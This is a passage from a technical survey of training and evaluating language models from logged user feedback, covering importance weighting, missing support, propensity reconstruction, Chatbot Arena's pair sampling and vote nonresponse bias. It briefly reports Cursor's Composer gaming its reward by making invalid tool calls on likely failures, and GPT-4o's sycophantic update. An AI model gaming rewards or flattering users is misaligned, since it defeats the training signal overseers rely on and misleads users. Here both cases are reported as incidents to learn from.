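Many logs don't have a usable sampling probability for every response. Some services ran at temperature 0 or cut off unlikely tokens, so the logging policy could never have produced certain responses, and even complete records would contain no votes on them. Other services sampled normally but didn't save the probabilities, which a team can often reconstruct, at least roughly.

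### What IPS leaves out

Responses with a propensity of zero never appear in the log, so every logged propensity is positive and nothing looks wrong. To see the effect, let $U(x)$ be the set of responses to prompt $x$ that the logging policy can't produce. The expected value of the IPS estimate is a sum over the other responses only:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{V}_{\text{IPS}}\big] = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{y \notin U(x)} \pi_{\text{log}}(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi_{\text{tgt}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(y \mid x)}\, r(x, y)$$

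$$= V(\pi_{\text{tgt}}) - \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{y \in U(x)} \pi_{\text{tgt}}(y \mid x)\, r(x, y).$$

The bias therefore equals the negative of the reward the target policy would receive from unsupported responses. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove this in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* and call the target policy's total probability on such responses the *support divergence*.

The customer-support agent from the first section shows how large the bias can be. Suppose each of its four options is a whole response, the logging policy sampled at temperature 0.5 with top-p 0.95, and the target policy samples at temperature 1 without truncation.

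| Response | Logging policy | Target policy | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| look up order | 0.909 | 0.637 | 60% |
| escalate case | 0.091 | 0.202 | 50% |
| ask to clarify | 0 | 0.142 | 80% |
| deny request | 0 | 0.019 | 10% |

The target policy's true approval rate is 0.599, but IPS gives 0.483 on average, no matter how long the log is. If we score a thumbs-up as 0 and a thumbs-down as −1, the true value is −0.401 and IPS gives −0.356, which is too high. The direction of the error depends on where zero lies on the scale, as with the losses in CRM.

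The mean importance weight is 0.839 here, although every logged propensity is correct. The earlier check that the mean is close to 1 applies only with full support. Without full support, the expected mean weight is 1 minus the support divergence. Self-normalization would raise the estimate to 0.576, which assumes that users like the missing responses as much as the others.

Clipping and variance penalties can't help, because they reduce variance and this error is bias. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with rewards between −1 and 0, in which a good policy has a value of −0.1 and a bad one has a value of −0.7. If 60% of the bad policy's responses are unsupported and receive a reward of −1, IPS omits −0.6 of its value and scores it at −0.1, the same as the good policy. Training may then choose the bad policy even with unlimited data.

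### Why truncation removes so much support

A language model's softmax gives every token a positive probability, because an exponential is never zero, so the untruncated model can in principle write any text. Top-p and top-k sampling remove some tokens at each step. A response is unsupported, meaning it has zero probability of being sampled, if it contains even one token that was removed at that step.

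Truncation excludes a larger share of responses as they get longer. Suppose top-p removes 1% of the probability at each step, and the target policy is the same model without truncation. The probability that a 100-token response from the target policy contains no removed tokens is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. For 500 tokens it is 0.7%, so more than 99% of the target policy's responses of that length could not have come from the logging policy. Using top-p for the target policy too doesn't fully solve this if it is a different model, because top-p may remove different tokens from each model.

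At temperature 0, the logging policy produces only one response per prompt. If a service draws both responses in a pair from the same model this way, the responses are identical and the vote provides no information about their quality. Pairs from two different models can still be informative, but only about those two responses.

### Three ways to train despite missing support

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies. *Action restriction* prevents the new policy from giving responses that the logging policy couldn't give. *Reward extrapolation* fills in a reward for each unsupported response, using either the worst possible reward or a regression model's prediction. *Policy restriction* allows unsupported responses but limits their total probability to $\kappa$ by requiring a mean importance weight of at least about $1 - \kappa$. In training, this amounts to shifting every reward by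 a constant, as BanditNet does.

They tested these on image classification and credit-card fraud data, converted so that the log contained feedback only on the chosen action. They created gaps by setting every propensity below 0.01 to zero. Plain IPS got worse as the gaps grew, and did particularly badly when rewards ran from −1 to 0. Action restriction also did poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best action. Regression generally did better than assuming the worst reward.

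Policy restriction and the doubly robust estimator, which uses a reward model to estimate rewards for unsupported actions, both did well on both datasets. When the reward model was given fewer input features and became less accurate, the doubly robust estimator did much worse, while policy restriction was unaffected because it doesn't use a reward model. On the image data, policy restriction's accuracy fell only from 88.4% to 84.7% as the share of unsupported actions rose from 43% to 81%. (The paper labels these figures as error rates, but they are read here as accuracy because the best selection method has the highest ones.) Sachdeva and colleagues recommend policy restriction for practical use.

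A limit on support divergence is harder to apply to long text. The guarantee for estimating this divergence from the mean weight depends on the smallest positive propensity. If that propensity is 0.01, an estimate within 0.05 at 95% confidence requires about 7 million records, and paragraphs would require far more records than any log contains. The limit is also hard to meet, because to keep 95% of 500-token responses within the support, the new policy can choose a removed token only about once in 10,000 steps.

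A team that has kept the old checkpoint and decoding settings can measure the gap directly, without any votes. It can generate responses from the target policy, run them through the old model, and count those that contain a token the old settings would have removed. The team can also use this setup for action restriction, by removing the old policy's forbidden tokens at each step, but the old model then has to run alongside the new one in production.

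Another option is to collect new votes only for the missing responses. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that reuses the log for actions it supports well and explores only the others online. In the customer-support example, only 16% of the target policy's responses would need new votes. With the 500-token responses above, more than 99% would need them, so reusing the old log would avoid very few new votes.

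### Learning from deterministic translations

Full support isn't always necessary for learning. In *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) improved translation systems with logs that contained only the best translation of each sentence. They argue that commercial services log this way to avoid showing users inferior translations.

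The researchers adapted a German-to-English translation system, trained mainly on parliamentary proceedings, web pages and news commentary, to TED talks. The original system translated about 122,000 sentences from the talks, and a simulated user scored each translation by its similarity to a human one. They measured success in BLEU, a standard score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with translations sampled at random from the original system.

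| Training objective | Gain, best translation only | Gain, sampled translations |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalized | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| With a reward model | 1.41 | 2.04 |
| With a rescaled reward model | 2.02 | 2.09 |

The system started at 22.76 points, and tuning on the human translations raised its score to 25.58. In a second task, adapting a French-to-English system to news, the best gain from deterministic logs was 1.13 points. Lawrence and colleagues conclude that deterministic logging is acceptable in practice.

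The deterministic objectives treat every propensity as 1. In *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017) analyze the problems with training on these objectives alone. The plain objective leads to propensity overfitting. The self-normalized version can reach its maximum by keeping some probability on one of the highest-scoring logged translations and removing it from all that scored lower. The removed probability could go to even worse translations, since nothing controls where it goes. A reward model reduces this problem because it can score translations that aren't in the log.

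The variety of the sentences also helped, because the same German word gets different English translations depending on the words around it. The log therefore contained alternatives for words and phrases even though it had only one translation per sentence. The system could use these alternatives because it was a linear model with 12 adjustable weights for TED talks and 14 for news, shared across all sentences, whereas a large language model can memorize individual responses.

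For a chatbot, this kind of exploration depends on users wanting the same things across prompts. Suppose a service at temperature 0 adds draft letters to its answers about eviction but not to those about deposits. If the eviction votes favor the letters, a model trained on them could start adding letters to deposit answers too. That would be a mistake if people want letters only when they face eviction, and the log couldn't reveal it because it has no votes on deposit answers with letters.

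The simulation was also favorable because its feedback was consistent and closely matched the final measure of success, whereas people disagree. The researchers used human translations to decide when to stop training, which a company with only user ratings couldn't do.

The researchers evaluated policies by assuming that a company could sample translations at random for a small share of traffic, rather than by relying on deterministic logs. Even with 10,000 sampled translations, the average errors in estimating the score of the better-tuned system ranged from 4.0 to 8.0 points on TED talks and from 1.0 to 7.8 on news. These errors are mostly much larger than the gains from training. A deterministic log may therefore help to train a better model without providing enough evidence that the model is better.

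### Rebuilding probabilities that nobody saved

If the service did sample at random, the right approach depends on which records the team has kept. The table lists the most trustworthy option first.

| What the team has | How it can proceed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint, contexts and settings | Score the responses again | Small differences between engines |
| All the checkpoints and their shares of traffic | Treat them as one mixed policy | Prompts or voters changed over time |
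| Only the logged responses and contexts | Fit a model to the responses | Errors that multiply with length |
| Rough propensities and a preference model | Use a doubly robust estimator | Both components may be wrong |

**Scoring the responses again** gives nearly the original probabilities, apart from the mismatch between engines described earlier. If the temperature is missing, the team can estimate it as the value that makes the logged tokens most probable. In the first section's example, the model's raw probabilities were 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and the log had 900 A's and 100 B's. The best-fitting temperature is $\log 4 / \log 9 \approx 0.63$, with a standard error of 0.03, which would fall to 0.003 with 100,000 such tokens.

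The sampled tokens also put a lower limit on top-p. For each one, we can add up the probabilities of all the tokens ranked above it, after applying the temperature. Top-p must be higher than the largest of these sums, because otherwise the server would have removed the token with that sum. These estimates assume the same settings throughout, so it is best to make them separately for each period or type of request.

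**Treating several models as one policy** means replacing the propensity with an average. If model $j$ wrote $n_j$ of the log's $n$ responses, the mixture is

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y \mid x) = \sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\, \pi_j(y \mid x).$$

The team doesn't need to know which model wrote which response. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl et al., 2010) shows that treating the logs as coming from a mixture of the models works even if each model was deterministic. Suppose a service gives only answer A on Monday and only answer B on Tuesday, with equal traffic on both days. Approval rates are 50% for A and 80% for B, and the target policy gives each answer half the time. Using each day's propensity of 1 gives every record a weight of 0.5, so the estimate is 0.325. In the mixture, both answers have a propensity of 0.5, so every weight is 1 and the estimate is 0.65, which is correct.

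This requires the same kinds of prompts and voters on both days. If Tuesday's users approve of everything more often, B will look better than it is. Strehl and colleagues also assume that the logging policies don't depend on the evaluation data. A company violates this assumption if it trains its second model on votes for the first and then pools both sets of votes. In that case, using the propensity from the model that wrote each response is safer, provided that this model supports the target policy.

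Pooling logs from several models carelessly can waste data, even when the individual propensities are known. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) shows that discarding one model's records can make an estimate more precise. Suppose model 1 gives A 90% of the time, model 2 gives B 90% of the time, and each wrote 500 responses. The approval rates are the same as before, and the target policy is identical to model 2.

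| Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Each record's own propensity, all records counted equally | 0.055 |
| Mixture propensity | 0.021 |
| Model 2's records only | 0.019 |
| Own propensities, with less weight on the noisier model's records | 0.019 |

*Off-policy Learning for Multiple Loggers* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2019) describes the method in the last row, which weights each model's records in inverse proportion to their variance. The mixture is nearly as precise here, and it works without knowing which model wrote each response. But it requires every model's probability for every response, so it can't be used on the French government's log, which includes many proprietary models.

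**Fitting a model to the logged responses** is the next option if the checkpoints are gone. Strehl and colleagues tried this on about a month of logs from an online advertising company. They estimated each propensity as the share of a page's visits on which the ad appeared, and raised any estimate below a threshold $\tau$ to that threshold. If the true propensities of the new policy's choices are all at least $\tau$, the bias of the resulting estimate is at most

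$$\frac{1}{\tau}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x \max_a \big(\pi(a \mid x) - \hat{\pi}(a \mid x)\big)^2},$$

where $\hat{\pi}(a \mid x)$ is the estimated propensity of ad $a$ on page $x$. For ads with true propensities below the threshold, the method can greatly underestimate a policy's value but doesn't overestimate it.

The log had about 880,000 ads and 3.4 million pages. Strehl and colleagues trained a policy on 35 million visits and tested it on 19 million later ones. With $\tau = 0.01$, the policy's estimated click rate was 1.93%, compared with 1.54% for choosing at random among the ads that had appeared on the page. With $\tau = 0.05$, the estimates fell to 1.32% and 1.11%. An ordinary click predictor that could choose any ad, even one never shown on that page, had an estimated click rate of zero. They checked whether it had found good ads that the log didn't cover, but its choices were implausible.

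### Why estimated propensities can beat true ones

When there are few actions, estimated propensities can give narrower confidence intervals than the true ones. In Narita and colleagues' advertising data, which had four ad designs and 57,619 records, the intervals were 7% to 34% narrower, depending on the estimation method.

*Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2018) reports a similar benefit for sequences of decisions. Estimates that used a behavior policy estimated from the same log often had smaller errors than those that used the true policy or one estimated from separate data, because propensities estimated from a log correct for chance variations in that log.

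This doesn't carry over easily to long text. Narita and colleagues assume that every action has a propensity above some fixed minimum and that the estimated propensities approach the true ones quickly as the log grows, and neither assumption is realistic for paragraphs. If each prompt appears only once, estimating propensities by counting gives every logged response a propensity of 1, which turns IPS into the objective for deterministic logs.

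A language model trained on the log can estimate smaller probabilities, but its errors multiply across the tokens of a response. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) proves that the bias from an estimated policy can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. If the estimated probability of each token is just 1% too low, the importance weight of a 500-token response is $0.99^{-500} \approx 150$ times too large. Narita and colleagues recommend a propensity model that overfits somewhat, but a language model that has memorized the log would greatly overestimate the propensities of the logged responses.

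Estimating propensities is more promising when a service chooses from a short list of models, system prompts or tools, as in the health-coach study. The estimates can correct for how often the service used each tool, but not for which words it wrote afterward.

A doubly robust estimator can reduce the harm from rough propensities, but it needs a preference model that is accurate on the target policy's responses. Both the propensities and the preference model are hard to check with only the old responses. Collecting some new votes on the target policy's responses would test the preference model directly.

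### Reserving traffic for exploration

New data can fix both problems without replacing the whole log. One approach is to sample a small, random share of responses at temperature 1 without top-p or top-k. If this share is 5%, the probability of every response under the mixed policy is at least 5% of its raw model probability. When the target policy is the untruncated model, no importance weight can then exceed 20, however long the response is. However, some users will see the unlikely text that truncation was meant to prevent.

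Another approach is to send a small share of traffic to the candidate model. If it writes 10% of the responses in the combined log, no weight computed from the mixture can exceed 10. The table compares a log of 10,000 old responses with a log of 9,000 old responses and 1,000 from the candidate. It uses the same spread of token ratios as the table of effective sample sizes in the previous section.

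| Tokens per response | Effective records, old log | Effective records, combined log |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,700 | 5,200 |
| 500 | 67 | 1,800 |
| 1,000 | fewer than 1 | 1,300 |

At 1,000 tokens, most of the information comes from the new responses, but the old log still adds the equivalent of about 300 records. This calculation needs both models' probabilities for every response, including the new ones.

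Logs from a policy designed for evaluation can even be more informative than logs from the target policy. *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* (2017) explains that sampling rare, high-reward outcomes more often can reduce the variance of the estimate. Suppose users always rated A at exactly 0.5 and B at exactly 0.8, and the target policy chose each half the time. If the logging policy chose A 38.5% of the time and B 61.5%, every importance-weighted rating would equal 0.65, the target policy's average rating, so one record would be enough. Choosing those proportions requires knowing the ratings in advance, and real votes are noisy, so the gain would be smaller in practice.

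### Designing pairs for training

Sampling can also make votes more useful for training. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, draw half of their pairs from the current model in the usual way. In the other half, one response comes from a policy that exaggerates what training has changed so far, and the other from a policy that partly reverses it. At each token, the two policies use the logits

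$$(1 + \beta)\, h_\theta - \beta\, h_{\text{ref}} \quad \text{and} \quad (1 - \beta)\, h_\theta + \beta\, h_{\text{ref}},$$

where $h_\theta$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ are the logits of the current model and the reference, and $\beta$ is the same number as in the DPO loss. If the current model gives one of two tokens a probability of 0.8, the reference gives it 0.5 and $\beta = 0.1$, the two policies give it 0.82 and 0.78. These small differences accumulate over a response.

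If votes follow the Bradley-Terry model, a theoretical version of the method makes the gradient of the DPO loss point approximately in the direction that most increases the true objective. The practical version leaves out some normalizing factors. Feng and colleagues tested it by training Llama 3.1 8B, with a reward model in place of human voters. All methods started from the same model, which had already been through one round of DPO. The last column of the table is the reward minus 0.1 times the divergence.

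| Sampling method | Reward | Divergence from reference | Combined objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current model | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 |
| Best and worst of eight | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 |
| One from the current model, one from the reference | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 |

PILAF matched the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. Each pair takes 1.5 times as much computation to generate, so using 40% fewer pairs reduces generation computation by only about 10%. The main saving is in the number of votes needed, which matters more when people supply them. It isn't clear how well the method works with human voters, who are less consistent than a reward model.

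PILAF doesn't help in the first round of training, when the current model and the reference model are the same. A team that uses it should record which policy generated each response and the probabilities after combining the logits, because the current model's own probabilities are not the propensities.

### Updating the model every few hours

A company with enough traffic can keep its data close to on-policy by deploying new versions often. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reported that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and that deploying a new version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor's training method needs samples from the model being trained, so old samples no longer qualify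 after an update.

In their simplified example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing, so showing a suggestion is worthwhile only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. Together, these changes mean the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, so the main benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions.

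By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar process for Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours, including regression tests before each release. In A/B tests, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The feedback was noisy, and each update needed a large batch. Neither account compares frequent updates with weighted training on an older log, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from fresh data.

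Few services have enough traffic to copy this approach. Tab handles about as many requests in a minute as the French government's site had collected votes in total by February 2026. Slower feedback is also a problem, because users may take hours to judge a long task.

Fresh data doesn't protect against mistakes in the log either. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in the training data as negative examples.

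## Correcting for which comparisons were shown and who answered

A ranking of two models based on a preference log can be wrong even if the log has the correct sampling probability for every response, because sampling is only one of the steps that produce a record. A router first picks which models will answer, and most users leave without voting after the responses are sampled.

### The steps behind a record

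For a vote between two responses, the probability of a record is a product:

$$P(u, x)\; P(m_1, m_2 \mid u, x)\; \pi_{m_1}(y_1 \mid x)\, \pi_{m_2}(y_2 \mid x)\; P(s \mid y_1, y_2)\; P(a \mid u, x, s)\; P(z \mid u, x, s, a).$$

User $u$ submits prompt $x$, and a router or an experiment assigns policies $m_1$ and $m_2$ to generate the responses. The interface shows the responses on a screen $s$, which includes their order and any request for feedback. The user votes ($a = 1$) or doesn't ($a = 0$), and $z$ is the vote.

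| Step | Who controls it | What to log or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A user and prompt arrive | Users | Log the date, language and type of user; estimate how the mix differs from the one of interest |
| A router assigns the policies | Company | Log the probability of the assignment |
| The policies write responses | Company | Log the sampling probabilities |
| The interface shows them | Company | Log each response's position and whether the screen asked for a vote |
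| The user votes or doesn't | User | Log every showing, including those without a vote; estimate the probability of voting |
| The user picks a response | User | Log the vote and its time |

An importance weight divides this product's value under a new system by its value under the old one, so any factor that stays the same cancels. The earlier estimators therefore needed only the response probabilities. However, if the voting step cancels, the result estimates the votes the new system would collect, not how satisfied all its users would be.

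Logging the router's probability adds only one number to each record, and leaving it out can cause large errors. Suppose half of a service's prompts are easy and half are hard. The router sends 90% of the easy prompts and 20% of the hard ones to a small model, and the rest to a large one. Every user leaves a rating.

| Model | Approval, easy prompts | Approval, hard prompts | Raw average | Weighted average |
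|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% | 40% | 73% | 60% |
| Large | 85% | 60% | 63% | 72.5% |

The large model is better on both easy and hard prompts, but the small model has a higher raw average rating because it gets mostly easy prompts. Dividing each rating by the probability that the router chose that model for that prompt gives the correct averages. This would fail if the router sent every hard prompt to the large model, because the log would have no ratings of the small model on hard prompts. Sending a few percent of prompts to a random model prevents this.

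### How Chatbot Arena picks its pairs

Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called Arena, is a good test of this kind of correction because its own software draws the pairs. With 50 models there are 1,225 possible pairs, and some need far more votes than others. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, proposed choosing pair $a$ with probability

$$P_t(a) \propto \sqrt{\frac{\hat{\Sigma}_a}{n_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{\hat{\Sigma}_a}{n_a + 1}},$$

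where $n_a$ is the number of votes on the pair so far and $\hat{\Sigma}_a$ is the estimated variance. This is the amount by which one more vote would narrow the pair's confidence interval. If the variances are equal, a pair with 100 votes is about 31 times as likely to come up next as a pair with 1,000. In a simulation based on 213,576 real votes, the rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates to a precision that took 6,800 with random pairs. For the models' overall scores the saving was small, with 16,400 votes instead of 17,200.

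Those scores come from a Bradley-Terry model that gives each language model one score. Chiang and colleagues multiply the loss on each vote by $1/P(a)$, so that every pair counts equally however often the site showed it. As with DPO, the weights matter only if the Bradley-Terry model is misspecified, which here means that one score per language model can't explain all the votes.

The site's actual sampling has differed from this rule. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) calculated each model's daily share of the battles they collected from January to March 2025. The highest share for any model from Google or OpenAI was 34%, compared with 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company. Arena's organizers replied that they show the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the user experience, but they dispute several of the paper's other figures. Arena's policy as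 of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, states that public models are typically sampled uniformly, with higher rates for new and leading ones. It also states that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities are.

That is true only if the weights use the right probabilities. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since July 2025 the site has weighted battles by the inverse of how often they appear, which widened its confidence intervals. An observed frequency is a reasonable substitute for a logged probability when there are few pairs and many votes. But a single frequency for the whole period fails if the sampling and the prompts change together.

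Singh and colleagues simulated such a change with four imaginary models. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on one type of task and 20% on the other. Suppose the site gets 10,000 battles of the first type in spring, when it shows this pair 10% of the time, and 10,000 of the second type in summer, when it shows the pair 1% of the time. The log then has 1,000 spring votes, of which B wins 900, and 100 summer votes, of which B wins 20. B's raw win rate is 84%. Weighting by the pair's overall frequency treats all 1,100 votes alike, so the estimate stays at 84%. Weighting each vote by the inverse of the pair's probability at the time gives $(900/0.1 + 20/0.01)/20{,}000 = 55\%$, which is the correct average over both seasons. Logging the pair's current probability with each vote would therefore fix the problem.

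It wouldn't if the site had retired D in spring. In the simulation, removing D halfway through changed the ranking of the remaining models, because D's old results still counted but no longer reflected the current tasks. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models they tracked had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. The prompts also changed, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

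Choosing which results to publish is another kind of selection. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model under different names, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise, but a developer who is allowed to withdraw the lower score still benefits from that noise. The size of the benefit is in dispute. Arena calculates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, which fades as new votes come in. The paper's simulation shows much larger gains, but they depend on how much the variants differ in quality. Weighting every battle correctly would not remove this bias. A company that tests many candidates should keep the results of all of them and collect new votes on the winner.

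### Near-copies and the Bradley-Terry model

How much the mix of pairs matters depends on how badly the Bradley-Terry model fits. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested it on 1.8 million Arena votes. Choice theorists have long predicted that one score per model would fail for near-copies. Two similar models write much the same answers, so voters judge them by the small differences, and the stronger model wins more often than the two scores suggest. The researchers therefore added a multiplier $k$ to the difference in scores:

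$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(k_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)\big).$$

Here $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the scores of models $i$ and $j$, and $k$ is 1 for unrelated models. The estimate of $k$ was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, more than the 60.3% implied by their results against other models.

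The estimate for versions is the least certain. It rests on 17 pairs of models and falls to 1.21 if the analysis keeps ties, which are more common between related models. The effect hardly changes the leaderboard, since about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. In a test of the correction, no model moved by more than 8 points.

The choice of pairs matters more to a company that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes between two versions were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points, no matter how many were collected. A company that controls its own pair sampling should therefore show the two versions side by side.

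The effect on DPO is still a hypothesis. Two responses from one policy are near-copies too, so a log that mixes such pairs with pairs from different models might need more than one value of $\beta$. In a dataset of votes on summaries, the multiplier for same-policy pairs was 1.17, but the effect wasn't clear in the training split alone. Anyone who logs which policy wrote each response can check for the effect.

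### When most users don't vote

A company can choose which answers to show, but it can't choose which users respond. Suppose a service shows answers A and B 1,000 times each. A satisfies 80% of users and B 60%. Dissatisfied users vote on either answer 10% of the time. Satisfied users vote on B 10% of the time but on A only 2% of the time, perhaps because A solves the problem in one line and they leave.

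| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 800 | 600 |
| Thumbs-up | 16 | 60 |
| Dissatisfied users | 200 | 400 |
| Thumbs-down | 20 | 40 |
| No vote | 964 | 900 |
| Approval among voters | 44% | 60% |

The ranking reverses even if the company knows the sampling probability of every response. A model trained on these votes would learn to prefer the worse answer.

The standard correction treats voting as another sampling step. Let $e_i$ be the *feedback propensity*, the probability that the user votes on record $i$, and let $a_i$ be 1 if they do and 0 otherwise. The IPS estimate becomes

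$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_{\text{tgt}}(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(y_i \mid x_i)} \cdot \frac{a_i}{e_i}\, r_i,$$

where $n$ counts all showings, with or without a vote. With the true propensities, A's 16 thumbs-up represent $16/0.02 = 800$ satisfied users and its 20 thumbs-down represent $20/0.1 = 200$ dissatisfied ones, so the estimate is 80%.

But the company can't observe those propensities, because it doesn't know which of the 964 silent users were satisfied. It can see only that 3.6% of A's users voted. Dividing all of A's votes by 0.036 gives 444 satisfied and 556 dissatisfied users, so the estimate is again 44% satisfied.

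This correction works if, among users who look the same in the log, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to vote. It then removes differences that can be explained from the log. Suppose 10% of users vote on legal questions and half of those voters approve, while 2% vote on cooking questions and 90% of those voters approve. With 1,000 showings of each, the raw approval rate is 68 out of 120, or 57%. Weighting by topic gives 70%, which is correct if the assumption holds within each topic.

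The log can't show whether the assumption is true, because it would contain the same 16 thumbs-up, 20 thumbs-down and 964 silent users if A satisfied only 44.4% of users and 3.6% of both satisfied and dissatisfied users voted. Without any assumption, A's true satisfaction rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 98%.

What an analyst can do is calculate how strong the bias would have to be to change the decision. If $q$ is the true share of satisfied users, and $e_+$ and $e_-$ are the probabilities that satisfied and dissatisfied users vote, then in a large log

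$$\frac{q}{1 - q} = \frac{\text{thumbs-up}}{\text{thumbs-down}} \cdot \frac{e_-}{e_+}.$$

If $e_-/e_+$ is the same for both answers, the voters' ranking is right, even if both approval rates are far too low. The ranking reverses only if the ratio is more than $1.5/0.8 \approx 1.9$ times as large for A as for B, and in the example it is five times as large.

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tried to use prior knowledge to correct for which users vote. Their method sorts conversations into topics and estimates how often satisfied and dissatisfied users vote in each. They tested it on UltraFeedback, treating GPT-4's ratings as the truth and simulating which users voted. The plain average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. With only weak assumptions about voting rates, their models were still off by 22 to 33 points, because many combinations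 of quality and voting rates fit the same counts. With an informative prior on the voting rates, the error fell to 4 to 13 points. The simulation supports the argument that outside information is necessary, but a real company wouldn't know whether its prior was right.

A random sample of users whom the service asks directly is a better source of outside information. If the service invited 1,000 users to rate A and 900 replied, of whom 720 were satisfied, the true rate would lie between 72% and 82%, whatever the other 100 thought. The log then needs a field for who was invited.

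Actions such as copying an answer are more common than votes, but they also leave some users' preferences unrecorded. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a satisfied user may not copy the answer, and that some responses invite such actions more than others. People copy code more readily than advice, for instance, so a model trained on copying could learn to write code where advice would be better.

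The people who vote may also differ from those the company wants to serve. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. They had experts judge a sample of the same battles, and the two experts preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 13B in 89% and 87% of cases, compared with 81% for the site's users. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in agreement to users overlooking factual errors. If a log records the type of user, an analyst can reweight the votes to match another population, but only for types that appear in the log.

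### The GPT-4o update

Even if every user voted, it would still be unclear what the votes measure. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward in training its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after the rollout finished.

OpenAI attributes only part of the problem to the ratings. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that separates the causes, so nobody outside the company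 can tell how much the ratings contributed.

Better weights probably wouldn't have prevented the release. Before launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which needs no importance weights, and the users in it seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the company relied on the positive results. IPS estimates what an A/B test would have measured, so at best it would have produced the same misleading result. A log could have helped only if it included other outcomes, such as expert reviews of a random sample of answers.

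### Learning from follow-up messages

Some newer methods learn from users' replies, which give reasons as well as a judgment. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, turn each correction into a set of rules, such as "use less technical language". The model rewrites its answer to follow the rules, and the rewrite and the original form a preference pair for DPO.

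The method discards conversations in which the user didn't reply. This is like training only on voters in the example with A and B, and it has the same bias if users who got a good answer tend to leave. The rewritten answer also never appeared in the original conversation, so a company that wants the answer's propensity has to record the probabilities during the rewrite. No user has confirmed that the rewrite is better.

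Wang and colleagues also compare the rules from the log with those the model would predict from the prompt alone. If the two are similar, the method trains on the pairs directly. If they differ, the feedback could be valuable or wrong, and they argue that the model can't distinguish the two cases. For those pairs, they train a separate critic to suggest revisions to the model's first draft. This limits the damage from bad feedback, but it doesn't correct for who replied.

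### Later turns that depend on earlier answers

A model's answer changes what the user writes next, so a new model would soon have different conversations from those in the log. Suppose the old model starts with a clarifying question 20% of the time and the new one 80%. Suppose also that users approve of the final answer 90% of the time after a clarifying question and 50% otherwise, and that the two models write the same final answers given the same conversation.

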